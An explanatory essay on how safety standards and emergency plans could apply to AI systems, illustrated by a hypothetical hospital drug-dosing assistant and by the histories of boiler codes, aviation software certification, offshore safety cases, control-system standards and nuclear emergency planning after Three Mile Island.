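# Safety standards and emergency plans for AI systems

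## What an AI safety standard and an emergency plan are

A safety standard is a published set of requirements meant to keep the risk of harm from a product or activity acceptably low. Boilers, lifts, toys and medical devices all have them. An AI safety standard can cover AI models, the data used to develop them, the products companies build with them and the settings where people use those products. An emergency plan is for cases where the standard was not enough. It sets out in advance who does what when something goes wrong, what triggers each action and how quickly it must happen.

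In a hypothetical example, a software vendor sells hospitals an AI assistant that suggests drug doses. A doctor enters the drug, the patient's age and weight, and the latest kidney results, and the assistant proposes a dose. The assistant runs on a general-purpose model that the vendor pays to use. Another company trained that model for all sorts of tasks, from writing emails to programming. Nobody involved can promise that the assistant will never suggest a wrong dose, so a standard for it must first settle how much risk is acceptable.

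### How standards define safety

Much of the vocabulary of safety standards comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their guide for people who draft standards, *Safety aspects* (2014), defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a tolerable risk is one that society accepts in a given context, based on its current values. The risk from an AI assistant that makes fewer errors than a tired junior doctor might therefore be tolerable in one country but not in another. The guide also advises drafters to avoid the adjective "safe" where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", for example, because the public tends to take such words as a promise that there is no risk.

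In that guide, harm means injury, or damage to health, property or the environment. The EU's 2024 AI Act adds damage to fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination, which is harder to assess with the older method. Engineers have scales for the severity of injuries, but Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, found no usable guidance for grading violations of rights. They report that European standard-setters hesitate to write any because they feel they lack both the expertise and the authority.

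Chinese standards also pose a translation problem, because Chinese has one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security, as the Center for AI Policy points out in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*. In English, "safety" means preventing harm in general, while "security" implies an adversary. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard for generative AI services, uses "security" in its own English title. Translators at Georgetown University mostly chose "safety", explaining that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems.

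A Chinese *ānquán* standard may cover faulty output, hacking and politically unwelcome content in one document. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), the researcher Alex Colville notes that violations of "core socialist values" come first on the official list of 31 risks. He warns Western researchers not to assume that shared words mean shared aims, though he grants that some of the 31 risks match international practice. It seems wisest to check which meaning of *ānquán* applies to each risk.

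### Who writes standards, and what makes them bind

The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, which send experts to technical committees. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, write most of the standards for the AI Act. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, also publishes standards, as do industry consortia. For example, the big payment-card companies jointly set the data-security rules for shops that take cards. Regulators sometimes write standards themselves. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), and the European Commission wrote "common specifications" for HIV and coronavirus tests. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, these specifications set even the number of experiments and the scores that a test must reach.

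Companies are heavily involved in drafting AI safety standards almost everywhere. About forty organisations drafted the Chinese standard, including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies know the technology best, and they will also have to comply with the standard, so outsiders want to see how it is drafted. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission to be more transparent about how EU standards for AI are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

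The WTO (2017), the body that administers world trade agreements, distinguishes standards, which are voluntary, from technical regulations, which are mandatory. A standard gains force through law, procurement, insurance or liability.

The law can encourage companies to follow a standard without requiring it. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal) gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities assume that it meets the part of the law the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to show compliance without this presumption. The Commission announced the first such listing for the AI Act on 19 October 2026, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard, EN 18286:2026, covers the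 quality management system that Article 17 requires of companies supplying high-risk AI, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

The law can also depend on standards. The dosing assistant would probably count as a medical device, and the AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply to AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the postponement partly to harmonised standards arriving late.

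China puts more pressure on developers to comply. Its generative AI standard is officially only recommended, but it is mandatory in practice because developers must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch, and the China Media Project reports that the model must meet the administration's standards to be approved.

Buyers can require suppliers to meet a standard even where no law applies. A hospital can write the standard into its purchase contract, and the Australian standard includes guidance for buyers who want to do this. But a single hospital has little bargaining power over the company that trained the model, even if it can put pressure on a small vendor.

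An insurer can also press a hospital to use an assistant that meets a recognised standard, by charging more or refusing cover if it doesn't. Liability comes last, after a patient has been harmed. A court then decides whether the vendor and the hospital took reasonable care, and it can judge their conduct against a recognised standard. In a presentation on regulatory design, the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese lists general duties and liability as a distinct type of rule, one that specifies the ultimate harm to avoid but leaves open the means of avoiding it, which a standard can supply.

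### Requirements on design, performance and process

A design requirement prescribes how to build something, while a performance requirement prescribes a result and lets the maker decide how to achieve it. In an example from the Mercatus Center, a research centre in Virginia, requiring every car to have a particular type of catalytic converter is a design requirement, and limiting exhaust emissions is a performance requirement.

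A process requirement prescribes how an organisation must manage its work. Under HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points), for example, a meat plant must identify where contamination could occur, choose the points at which it can control the danger, set a limit for each, and keep records of its checks. The plant chooses its own limits and equipment. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts the three kinds of requirement by when the regulator intervenes. Process rules apply while a firm is planning, design rules while it is acting, and performance rules once there is an output to measure.

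For the dosing assistant, a design requirement might be that ordinary code, separate from the model, checks every suggestion against the maximum dose in the hospital's drug list. A performance requirement might allow at most one suggestion in 10,000 to exceed that maximum. A process requirement might be that the vendor keeps a register of known hazards and reviews it every quarter.

The *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* requires member states to write technical regulations in terms of performance rather than design wherever appropriate. ISO/IEC give drafters the same advice, using the example of a requirement that a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h stop within a set number of metres. Anyone can check this by measuring the stopping distance, and manufacturers remain free to design better brakes.

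AI standards have nevertheless leaned towards process. Coglianese and Lazer expect process rules to work best where firms differ greatly and regulators find results hard to monitor, and both are true of AI. Pouget and Zuhdi explain why the results are hard to monitor. Engineers can judge a machine-learning system only by testing it, whereas they can take conventional software apart and check each piece against its specification. Good test results are weak evidence about situations the tests left out. Many AI standards therefore concentrated on governance, transparency and human control and stayed vague about technical matters, at least as of early 2024. The first harmonised standard under the AI Act also deals with process, since it covers quality management.

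One argument for process rules is that they leave decisions to the people who know most about the risks, who may find cheaper and better solutions than a regulator would. But "good management" is a vague idea, as Coglianese and Lazer concede. A vendor could hold every review meeting, file every record, and still ship an assistant that confuses milligrams with micrograms.

### Four layers, and who answers for each

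The technical layer consists of the model, its algorithms, the computers that run it and the security around them. Suppose the model occasionally reads micrograms as milligrams when a patient's notes use both units, causing a thousandfold overdose. The developer could have caught the fault by testing unit conversion, and could have told its customers how often it occurs.

The data layer covers the data that developers use to train, adjust and test the model, plus any data the model looks up in use, here the hospital's drug list. Suppose the vendor adjusted and tested the model using only adult patients' records. The assistant now suggests adult doses for children, and the tests miss the error because they include no children's records either. The vendor could have added children's records or blocked the assistant for patients under eighteen. The AI Act requires data with "appropriate statistical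 properties", but as Pouget and Zuhdi observe, it does not specify which ones.

The vendor delivers the product layer, which consists of the screen, the safeguards, the manual and the updates. In this version of the example, the screen copies the suggested dose into the order form, where one click confirms it. Nothing blocks a dose above the maximum, and the manual only tells doctors to check. The vendor's designers could have prevented the overdose that follows. Among the remedies, ISO/IEC rank designing out the hazard first, guards and protective devices second, and information for the user third. That information must never replace the other two because people may not follow it.

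The application layer is the use of the product in a particular setting, here one hospital and its wards. After eight months without a wrong dose, the management drops the pharmacist's second check to save time. In the ninth month a wrong dose goes through. The hospital could have prevented this by keeping the check. ISO/IEC caution in general that a lack of past accidents does not necessarily mean a low risk. The vendor also bears some responsibility, because people become less careful around machines that usually work. ISO/IEC expect drafters of standards to allow for such "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use the supplier did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour.

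Most harm requires failures in more than one layer. If the model confuses units, the error kills a patient only if the order form doesn't block it and no pharmacist checks the order. Each party can then truthfully say that someone else should have stopped it, which is a good reason for a standard to cover all four layers and assign the duties in each. Official Chinese documents use their own layer schemes, while the Australian standard sorts duties by role. Its "developers" provide models and components, and its "deployers" supply or use a system to offer a product or service. Under that definition, the vendor, which controls the screen, and the hospital, which controls the ward, are both deployers.

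### Incidents, and the limit that triggers the plan

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, though each law and guide defines it a little differently. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. If a nurse gives the thousandfold dose and the patient suffers, that is an incident, but if the pharmacist spots the error in time, it is a near miss. The hospital can learn nearly as much about the fault from the near miss, without the patient being harmed.

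A severity level describes how bad a harm is. Pouget and Zuhdi give a simple scale like those manufacturers use. "Negligible" means no injury or temporary discomfort, "moderate" means a minor injury that needs medical treatment, and "significant" means a serious injury, permanent impairment or death. Manufacturers combine severity with likelihood to decide which risks they must reduce before selling a product. During an emergency, responders can use the same levels to decide whom to wake if it happens at night.

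Containment means stopping an incident from spreading. The hospital switches the assistant off on every ward and doctors go back to the printed drug list, while the vendor suspends the same version elsewhere. Recovery is the return to normal service. It takes longer because staff have to trace the patients who received wrong doses, find and fix the cause, and test the fix before turning the assistant back on.

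HACCP links a standard to an emergency plan. Each control point in the meat plant has a critical limit, and the plant's written plan must already contain the steps to take if a reading goes past it. As Coglianese and Lazer describe the rules, the firm has to keep the affected food off the market, find and remove the cause, bring the control point back within its limit and take steps to prevent a repeat. A standard that required only meetings and records would have no such limit to trigger an emergency plan. Under HACCP, each firm must set its own limits and may set them badly. American meat plants need no prior approval for their plans, although inspectors can find fault with them later.

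The same arrangement could work for the dosing assistant, but a single hospital would see too few excessive suggestions to detect a change quickly. Suppose the limit is one excessive suggestion in 10,000 and the hospital requests 200 suggestions a day. At the limit, staff see one excessive suggestion every 50 days. If a model update makes the fault ten times as common, they see one every five days, and they may need weeks to be sure the rate has changed. A vendor that collects reports from 100 such hospitals would see the count rise from two a day to twenty, and would know within a day or so. Whoever can pool the reports should therefore be responsible for the trigger, and the plan has to require each hospital to send them in.

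The plan should also start after a single death, whatever the rate, or after a kind of failure that nobody foresaw, for which the standard has no limit. For those cases, the plan has to give someone on the ward the authority to switch the assistant off on their own judgement.

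## How boilers, aircraft, oil platforms and control systems got safety standards, 1905 to 2010

Someone has to justify a safety limit, such as one excessive dose in 10,000, and then check that the product stays within it. Boiler makers, aircraft makers, oil companies and control engineers all faced both tasks, usually after people had died.

### Boilers

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company counted 170 American boiler explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, published in Scientific American the following March. Owners were also raising boiler pressure to get more work out of their engines. A typical rating rose from 30 pounds per square inch (psi) in 1850 to 80 psi in 1890, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME).

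At 7:50 on the morning of 20 March 1905, the boiler of the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, exploded. More than 400 people worked there. The City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) describes how the roof fell in, the four floors collapsed on top of one another, and fire took hold with survivors pinned under timber and machinery. The explosion killed 58 people and injured 117. (ASME dates it to 10 March, but The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), which Hartford published within weeks, agrees with the city.)

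No American state had a legal boiler code at the time, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. Massachusetts set up a Board of Boiler Rules in 1907 and Ohio followed in 1911, so manufacturers could face different rules in every state. ASME began work on a common code in 1911 and published the first edition, 114 small pages long, in 1915.

The code's central formula gives the highest pressure at which a boiler may work:

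P = (tensile strength × thickness × joint efficiency) / (radius × safety factor)

Steam pushes the two halves of a cylindrical boiler shell apart, and the steel plate holds them together. A wider boiler gives the steam more surface to push on, while a thicker plate has more metal to resist it. The riveted seam is weaker than the rest of the shell because the rivet holes remove metal. The New York Department of Labor's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* define joint efficiency as the strength of a length of seam divided by the strength of the same length of solid plate.

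A boiler with a radius of 30 inches might be made of half-inch steel plate that breaks at 55,000 psi, with a seam 80% as strong as the plate. The shell should burst at about 733 psi (55,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 / 30). With a safety factor of 5, the owner may run it at up to about 147 psi. If rust thins the plate to 0.4 inches, the limit falls to about 117 psi. An inspector can check these limits with a few measurements and the strength the steelmaker stamped on the plate.

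The safety factor covers what the formula leaves out, such as hidden cracks, bad rivets and careless stokers. Manufacturers were building high-pressure boilers before anyone properly understood why they failed, according to Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022), and for decades they learned mostly from accidents. A margin was a sensible way to deal with that ignorance because stress in the plate rises steadily with pressure, so a shell that can take 733 psi can also take 147 psi.

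ASME is a private society and cannot compel anyone to follow its code. The states gave the code legal force, and parts of it are now law in 49 states and all the Canadian provinces. The California Industrial Accident Commission, for example, required owners to report their boilers every January and, on 14 days' notice, to prepare them for an internal inspection or a hydrostatic test. In a hydrostatic test, the inspector fills the boiler with water and raises the pressure above the working level. If the shell gives way, it leaks instead of exploding, because water stores far less energy than steam.

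Insurers inspected boilers long before there was a code. Hartford had to pay when a boiler it insured blew up, so it had good reason to check for defects first. One of its tallies from 1889–90, in The Locomotive, lists 8,746 defects, 681 of them dangerous. The inspectors had found overloaded safety valves and even boilers without a pressure gauge.

Deaths fell enormously. Boilers and pressure vessels together killed 12 people in 2001, according to ACHR News' *Boiler Injuries Increased in 2001* (2002), against 259 from boilers alone in 1880. The American population had grown more than fivefold in between, so the risk per head fell by a factor of more than 100. (The same report counts 2,219 "incidents" in 2001, but the National Board of boiler inspectors uses that word for any failure from a listed cause, however small.)

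It is hard to say how much of the fall is due to the code, because over the same 120 years factories replaced steam engines with electric motors, and boiler makers got better steel, welding and automatic controls. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, an econometric study of nineteenth-century steamboats, compares explosions and deaths with the amount of traffic. It finds that a federal law of 1838 made no clear difference and that a law of 1852 cut explosions sharply at first. But boilers had been getting safer per person-mile from the beginning, and federal research on boilers may have done more than regulation. The 1838 law ordered inspections without giving inspectors a proper test to apply, while the 1852 law added pressure tests and a maximum pressure. This may explain why the laws had different effects, though two laws are a small sample.

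### Aircraft

Aviation regulators grade failures by how much harm they could do and set a limit on how often failures of each grade may occur. The grade also determines how carefully the manufacturer must develop any software involved.

| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Target per flight hour | Software level in DO-178 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | below 10⁻³ | D |
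| Major | Much more work for the crew, discomfort or slight injuries | below 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | below 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | below 10⁻⁹ | A |

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion, came from a rough calculation. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of those, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, a number they admitted was arbitrary, and allowed each a hundredth of that rate. The result is still reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of experiencing any particular one of these failures.

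The numerical target leaves out software faults. Engineers can measure how fast a mechanical part wears out, but a software fault is present from the first day and causes a failure only when a particular input triggers it. Regulators therefore rely on DO-178, a standard that the American aviation body RTCA first published in 1982. It covers how companies specify, write, review and test the code. The 1992 version, DO-178B, has 28 objectives for level D and 66 for level A. At level A, the tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. If the code deploys the brakes only when the wheels are turning and the aircraft is on the ground, one pair of tests must differ only in whether the wheels are turning, and another only in whether the aircraft is on the ground.

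None of this measures how often the software fails. Software reliability specialists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini complained that regulators demanded a very low probability of failure, could not prove that a system achieved it, and so certified the system by another, insufficient method. They conceded that some colleagues called this description a caricature.

After n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that a system's probability of failing in each trial is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because a system that fails with probability p in each trial has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n trials without failing. That chance is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small, and it drops to 5% when np is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that the dosing assistant exceeds the maximum dose no more than once in 10,000 suggestions,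 its vendor would need 30,000 realistic test cases without an excess, which a computer can run quickly.

To show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the manufacturer would need three billion hours of testing without a failure. A thousand test rigs running day and night would take about 340 years. Even then, the result would hold only for that version of the software, since a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it fixes.

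Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They considered an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and has watched it run for t₀ hours without failing. For that observer, the probability that the program survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, and an even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours first. A shorter run would be enough only if the observer started with strong evidence from elsewhere that the program is reliable.

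Littlewood and Strigini then looked for such evidence and found that each kind was insufficient. Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often are removed first. In the tests of one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Even if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, someone with no other information should put the chance of failure next time at one in twelve. Several teams can write the same program separately so that if one version fails, another may still work, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Mathematical proofs apply to a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

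A boiler maker would use thicker plate to add a margin of safety. Software has no equivalent, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than when a load gets too high. Software that passes a hard test may therefore still fail an easier one.

Some engineers concluded from this that probabilities don't belong in arguments about design faults. Others took it as a defence of DO-178B, reasoning that regulators can't reasonably demand a proof that nobody can supply. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejected both views. They argued that choosing between two sets of development practices means asking which makes accidents rarer, and that this is a question about probability. They also regretted that the industry had collected so little evidence on which practices do so. Meanwhile, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible,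 which shifted part of the doubt from the number of tests to whether the test equipment can be trusted.

Regulators certified the Airbus A320, although *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, who headed avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority, conceding that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software. Aviation partly makes up for this uncertainty by learning from aircraft in service. Under an international rule dating from 1951, accident investigators look for causes and do not assign blame. In the United States, the investigating board has been independent of the regulator since the mid-1970s, so it can criticise the regulator's decisions.

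Pilots also report near misses. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia because the crew had misunderstood an ambiguous approach instruction, and all 92 people aboard died. A United Airlines crew had nearly done the same thing six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. NASA removes names from the reports. To encourage reporting, the FAA generally waives penalties for people who report their unintentional violations within ten days.

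Arnold Barnett of MIT calculated that a passenger's chance of dying on a flight fell from about one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to about one in 7.9 million in 2008–2017. As with boilers, the technology also improved, including engines, navigation and the alarms that warn of approaching ground. Investigators prompted some of those improvements, so it makes little sense to treat them all as a separate explanation for the decline.

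The Boeing 737 MAX exposed a weakness in how regulators check aircraft. The FAA can't examine every part of an airliner, so it authorises employees of the manufacturer to approve much of the design. The MAX had larger engines that changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when sensor readings indicated too steep an angle to the airflow. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings set it off repeatedly on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

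Boeing had graded an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise and counter it within seconds. A congressional investigation found in 2020 that Boeing then made MCAS about four times as powerful during development, and that important FAA staff did not learn of the change. DO-178 could not have prevented the crashes, because it checks whether code meets its requirements, and the MCAS code met requirements that were wrong. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

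The problem was that the manufacturer had chosen the system's severity grade, which determines how much scrutiny a system gets. Delegation alone is a poor explanation, because the FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became safer. In December 2020 Congress barred the FAA from delegating approval of certain critical new features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

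### Oil platforms

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea restarted a pump after maintenance. Flammable condensate leaked from a flange and exploded, and 167 people died. *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, by Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, traces the British offshore rules of the time to licence clauses that the government wrote in the 1930s for drilling on land. Companies had to comply with these detailed rules but had little incentive to study what could go wrong on their own platforms.

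A public inquiry under Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, made 106 recommendations in 1990. The government moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. It also adopted Cullen's central proposal, that every operator submit a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an installation is safe enough for its stated use. Nuclear and chemical plants already had similar documents. Barrell, who ran HSE's offshore division, remarked in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that governments and industry often notice the gaps in their rules only after a major accident.

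The HSE regulations took effect in May 1993, and operators had fully implemented them by November 1995, according to *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996). An operator must identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, show how it controls them, and describe its safety management and auditing. It must also show that it has reduced the risk to "as low as is reasonably practicable". In British practice, that means adding protection until the next measure would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth.

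For a gas leak like Piper Alpha's, the operator might argue that a fire cannot reach the living quarters before everyone has left. It would have to support this with the response time of the gas detectors, the results of fire tests on the dividing wall and the time people need to evacuate. HSE accepts or rejects the safety case before the installation starts operating. Operators have to explain in the safety case why their equipment is enough, whereas under the old rules they had to install specified equipment.

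Acheampong and colleagues tried to measure the effect using reported leaks of oil and gas from 1995 to 2011. Leaks per installation fell by about 3.2% a year after allowing for age, location and water depth. They credit both the companies and the regulator, but the trend is no longer statistically significant once the model includes the oil price. They also have no figures from before 1992 for comparison. In their year-by-year estimates, the leak rate stays within about 8% of the 1995 level from 1996 to 2004 and starts to decline only in 2005, twelve years after the regulations took effect. The estimate for 2011 is almost five times the 1995 level, so the yearly figures may not be very reliable.

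Later leak counts are mixed. Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster* reports that an industry campaign begun in 2010 cut leaks by 48% by March 2013, just short of its target. This drop may be due to the campaign rather than the safety case. Operators still reported 73 leaks in 2016. Howard Harte, HSE's offshore operations manager, told Offshore Technology that small leaks were falling but that major ones, the kind that destroyed Piper Alpha, showed no discernible reduction. Because major leaks are rare, a real improvement could take years to show in the counts.

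The best-known criticism of safety cases is Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft. The Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, found that leaking fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod that should have identified this danger. But the people involved assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service was safe, and they treated the work as a paperwork exercise. When BAE handed the case over, it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

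Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but change how people prepare them. He proposed calling them "risk cases", because people who set out to show that something is safe tend to look for reassurance. He also wanted them to be short and written by the people who operate the equipment, not by consultants. His findings show that a regulator can receive a complete set of documents about a dangerous machine, so someone independent has to read the argument and look for flaws in it, though they do not show that safety cases fail in general.

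### Control systems

By the 1990s, factories and refineries were using computers for safety tasks such as shutting a valve when the pressure got too high. HSE's *Out of Control* (1995) examined 34 incidents involving control systems and traced 44% of them mainly to a bad specification and another 21% to changes made after the system had entered service.

IEC 61508, a standard published between 1998 and 2000, covers the whole life of a control system, from the first hazard study to scrapping. It deals with "functional safety", the part of safety that depends on a system doing the right thing when needed. The engineer first works out how often the hazard would arise without protection and how often an accident would be tolerable. The difference determines how reliable the protection must be.

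Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor rises dangerously once in 10 years, and would burst the vessel if nothing stopped it. If the company will tolerate one burst in 50,000 years (2 × 10⁻⁵ a year), the shutdown system may fail at most once in every 5,000 times the plant needs it (2 × 10⁻⁵ / 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁴).

The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For protection that rarely has to act, SIL 1 allows a failure probability between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ per demand, and each higher level is ten times stricter. The shutdown system needs SIL 3, because its figure of 2 × 10⁻⁴ falls between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. By the rule of three, 15,000 simulated pressure rises without a failure would support that figure. That is a lot of testing, but an engineer can do it if the simulations resemble real emergencies.

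For hardware, engineers can calculate the failure probability from records of how often valves and sensors break. For software, IEC 61508 recommends techniques, with more of them at higher levels. As with DO-178, following good practice makes faults less likely but doesn't show how many remain. Littlewood and Strigini called it astonishing that, by 2011, users of the standard still could not agree on what reliability can be inferred from following the practices for a given SIL. At SIL 4 the standard also strongly recommends statistical testing, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard itself recognises such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

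IEC 61508 is voluntary, but regulators often treat it as evidence of good practice, and buyers of industrial equipment ask for certificates from testing companies. There is little evidence that it prevents accidents. Littlewood and Strigini found little hard data on how well the recommended techniques work, and blamed this partly on commercial secrecy.

### Physics, failure counts, inspectors and insurers

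Engineers in all four industries could rely on physics for at least part of the problem. They could calculate when a plate would burst or how long a wall would resist a fire, though they had no such calculations for software. Nobody can calculate from a language model's design how often it will confuse milligrams with micrograms, so a vendor has to rely on tests.

The older industries could also count their failures, because an exploding boiler or a missing aircraft is hard to overlook. An AI system's errors can be harder to notice, since a wrong dose may look like a worsening illness and a biased loan decision may look like an ordinary refusal. Without a reliable count, a regulator can't tell whether a standard is working. Even offshore, where operators reported leaks for years, it remained uncertain whether the standards worked.

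Boiler inspectors had a legal right of entry and a pressure formula to apply. Authorities can also inspect AI developers, and China already requires them to file certain models before launch, but no one has an equivalent formula for AI. A boiler also changes little between inspections, apart from rust, whereas a developer can replace a model overnight. Hartford could set its premiums using years of records on explosions and defects, but AI insurers don't have comparable records yet.

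AI companies could already use the older methods of hazard analysis. But as of September 2025, the leading developers' safety frameworks described no systematic method for finding hazards, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025).

They could also copy the chemical plant and put something simple between the complicated system and the harm, in this case separate code that blocks any dose above a listed maximum. If the hospital's assistant makes 200 suggestions a day and one in 10,000 is an excessive dose, it would propose about seven excessive doses a year. If the hospital accepts one reaching the order form per century, the code may miss no more than about one in 730. The vendor could support that figure by testing the code on about 2,200 varied overdoses, provided it blocked them all. The code is short enough for an engineer to read in full, and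 it stays the same when the developer updates the model. But a dose below the maximum can still be wrong for a patient with failing kidneys, and for those errors the hospital would still depend on the model and on the people checking it.

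## How emergency plans became compulsory in nuclear power, chemicals and computing, 1979 to 2025

A safety standard can make accidents rarer, but people also need to know what to do when one happens. Until 1980 an American reactor could get an operating licence even if the surrounding state had no evacuation plan. Chemical plants and computer networks could also operate without emergency plans, and in all three fields it took an accident to change the rules.

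### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open in a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the response was chaotic. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate, and its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* is the source for much of what follows.

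The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had required the plant's owner to plan for the public only within two miles, a distance calculated from the worst accident the plant was designed to withstand. Pennsylvania wanted plans out to five miles, but no community within that distance had one, and the county plans had no detailed evacuation arrangements. The existing plans classified accidents differently and had different rules on which officials to notify. The commission found that planning was weak partly because the NRC trusted the reactor's safeguards and did not want to alarm the public.

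The NRC took about two days to grasp how serious the accident was. On the Friday, its senior staff recommended an evacuation based on partly false information. The same day, Pennsylvania's radiation experts told Governor Dick Thornburgh that nobody needed protection because the measured levels were low. The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, wanted pregnant women and young children to leave because he feared a sudden release. Both views were reasonable, but nobody had settled beforehand whether to act on measured radiation or on the risk of a sudden release. Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. About 40% of all residents within 15 miles left anyway.

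Some NRC officials then wrongly concluded that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor could explode, and outside laboratories did not correct them until Sunday. Meanwhile, planners hurriedly drew up plans for 10- and 20-mile evacuations. Several hospitals were in those wider zones, and their administrators needed far more than the few hours' notice the NRC expected to give. From Saturday, the state's emergency director was no longer in the governor's briefings, so he and the county officials had to follow the accident mainly through the news.

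### The American nuclear rule

The NRC's *Emergency Planning*, a rule published in August 1980, aimed to ensure that plants and their neighbours could protect people in an emergency. Under the current version, *Emergency plans* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a new reactor can get an operating licence only if the NRC finds "reasonable assurance" that the plant and its neighbours can and will do this. The NRC reviews the owner's plan, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) reviews the state and local plans.

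The plans have to meet 16 standards. Several cover who is responsible for what, who is on shift at the plant, which outside organisations will help, who gets training and who keeps the plan up to date. Others require a common classification of emergencies, notification procedures, reliable communications and regular information for residents. The plant needs emergency facilities and a way to estimate where radiation is spreading. Planners have to prepare evacuation, sheltering and iodine tablets, limit emergency workers' radiation doses, arrange medical care for contaminated casualties and plan for recovery. They also have to hold exercises and correct any weaknesses these reveal.

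An appendix to the Code of Federal Regulations sets minimum requirements for the plans and names four classes of emergency.

| Class | State of the plant | What it sets in motion |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may have declined, but no release needing an outside response is expected | The plant notifies the authorities and checks that staff are ready |
| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or may do so; any release should be small | The plant calls in extra staff and opens its technical support centre |
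| Site area emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed or probably will; doses beyond the site should stay below federal guideline levels | Monitoring teams go out, the emergency operations facility opens and authorities prepare to protect residents |
| General emergency | The core is melting or soon may, and the containment could fail | The plant recommends evacuation or sheltering, and officials decide and warn the public |

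Each plant ties these classes to emergency action levels, such as a particular water level in the reactor or reading on a radiation monitor. An operator who sees the reading can look up the class. The plant's emergency director can also use judgement to declare an emergency for events that the action levels don't cover.

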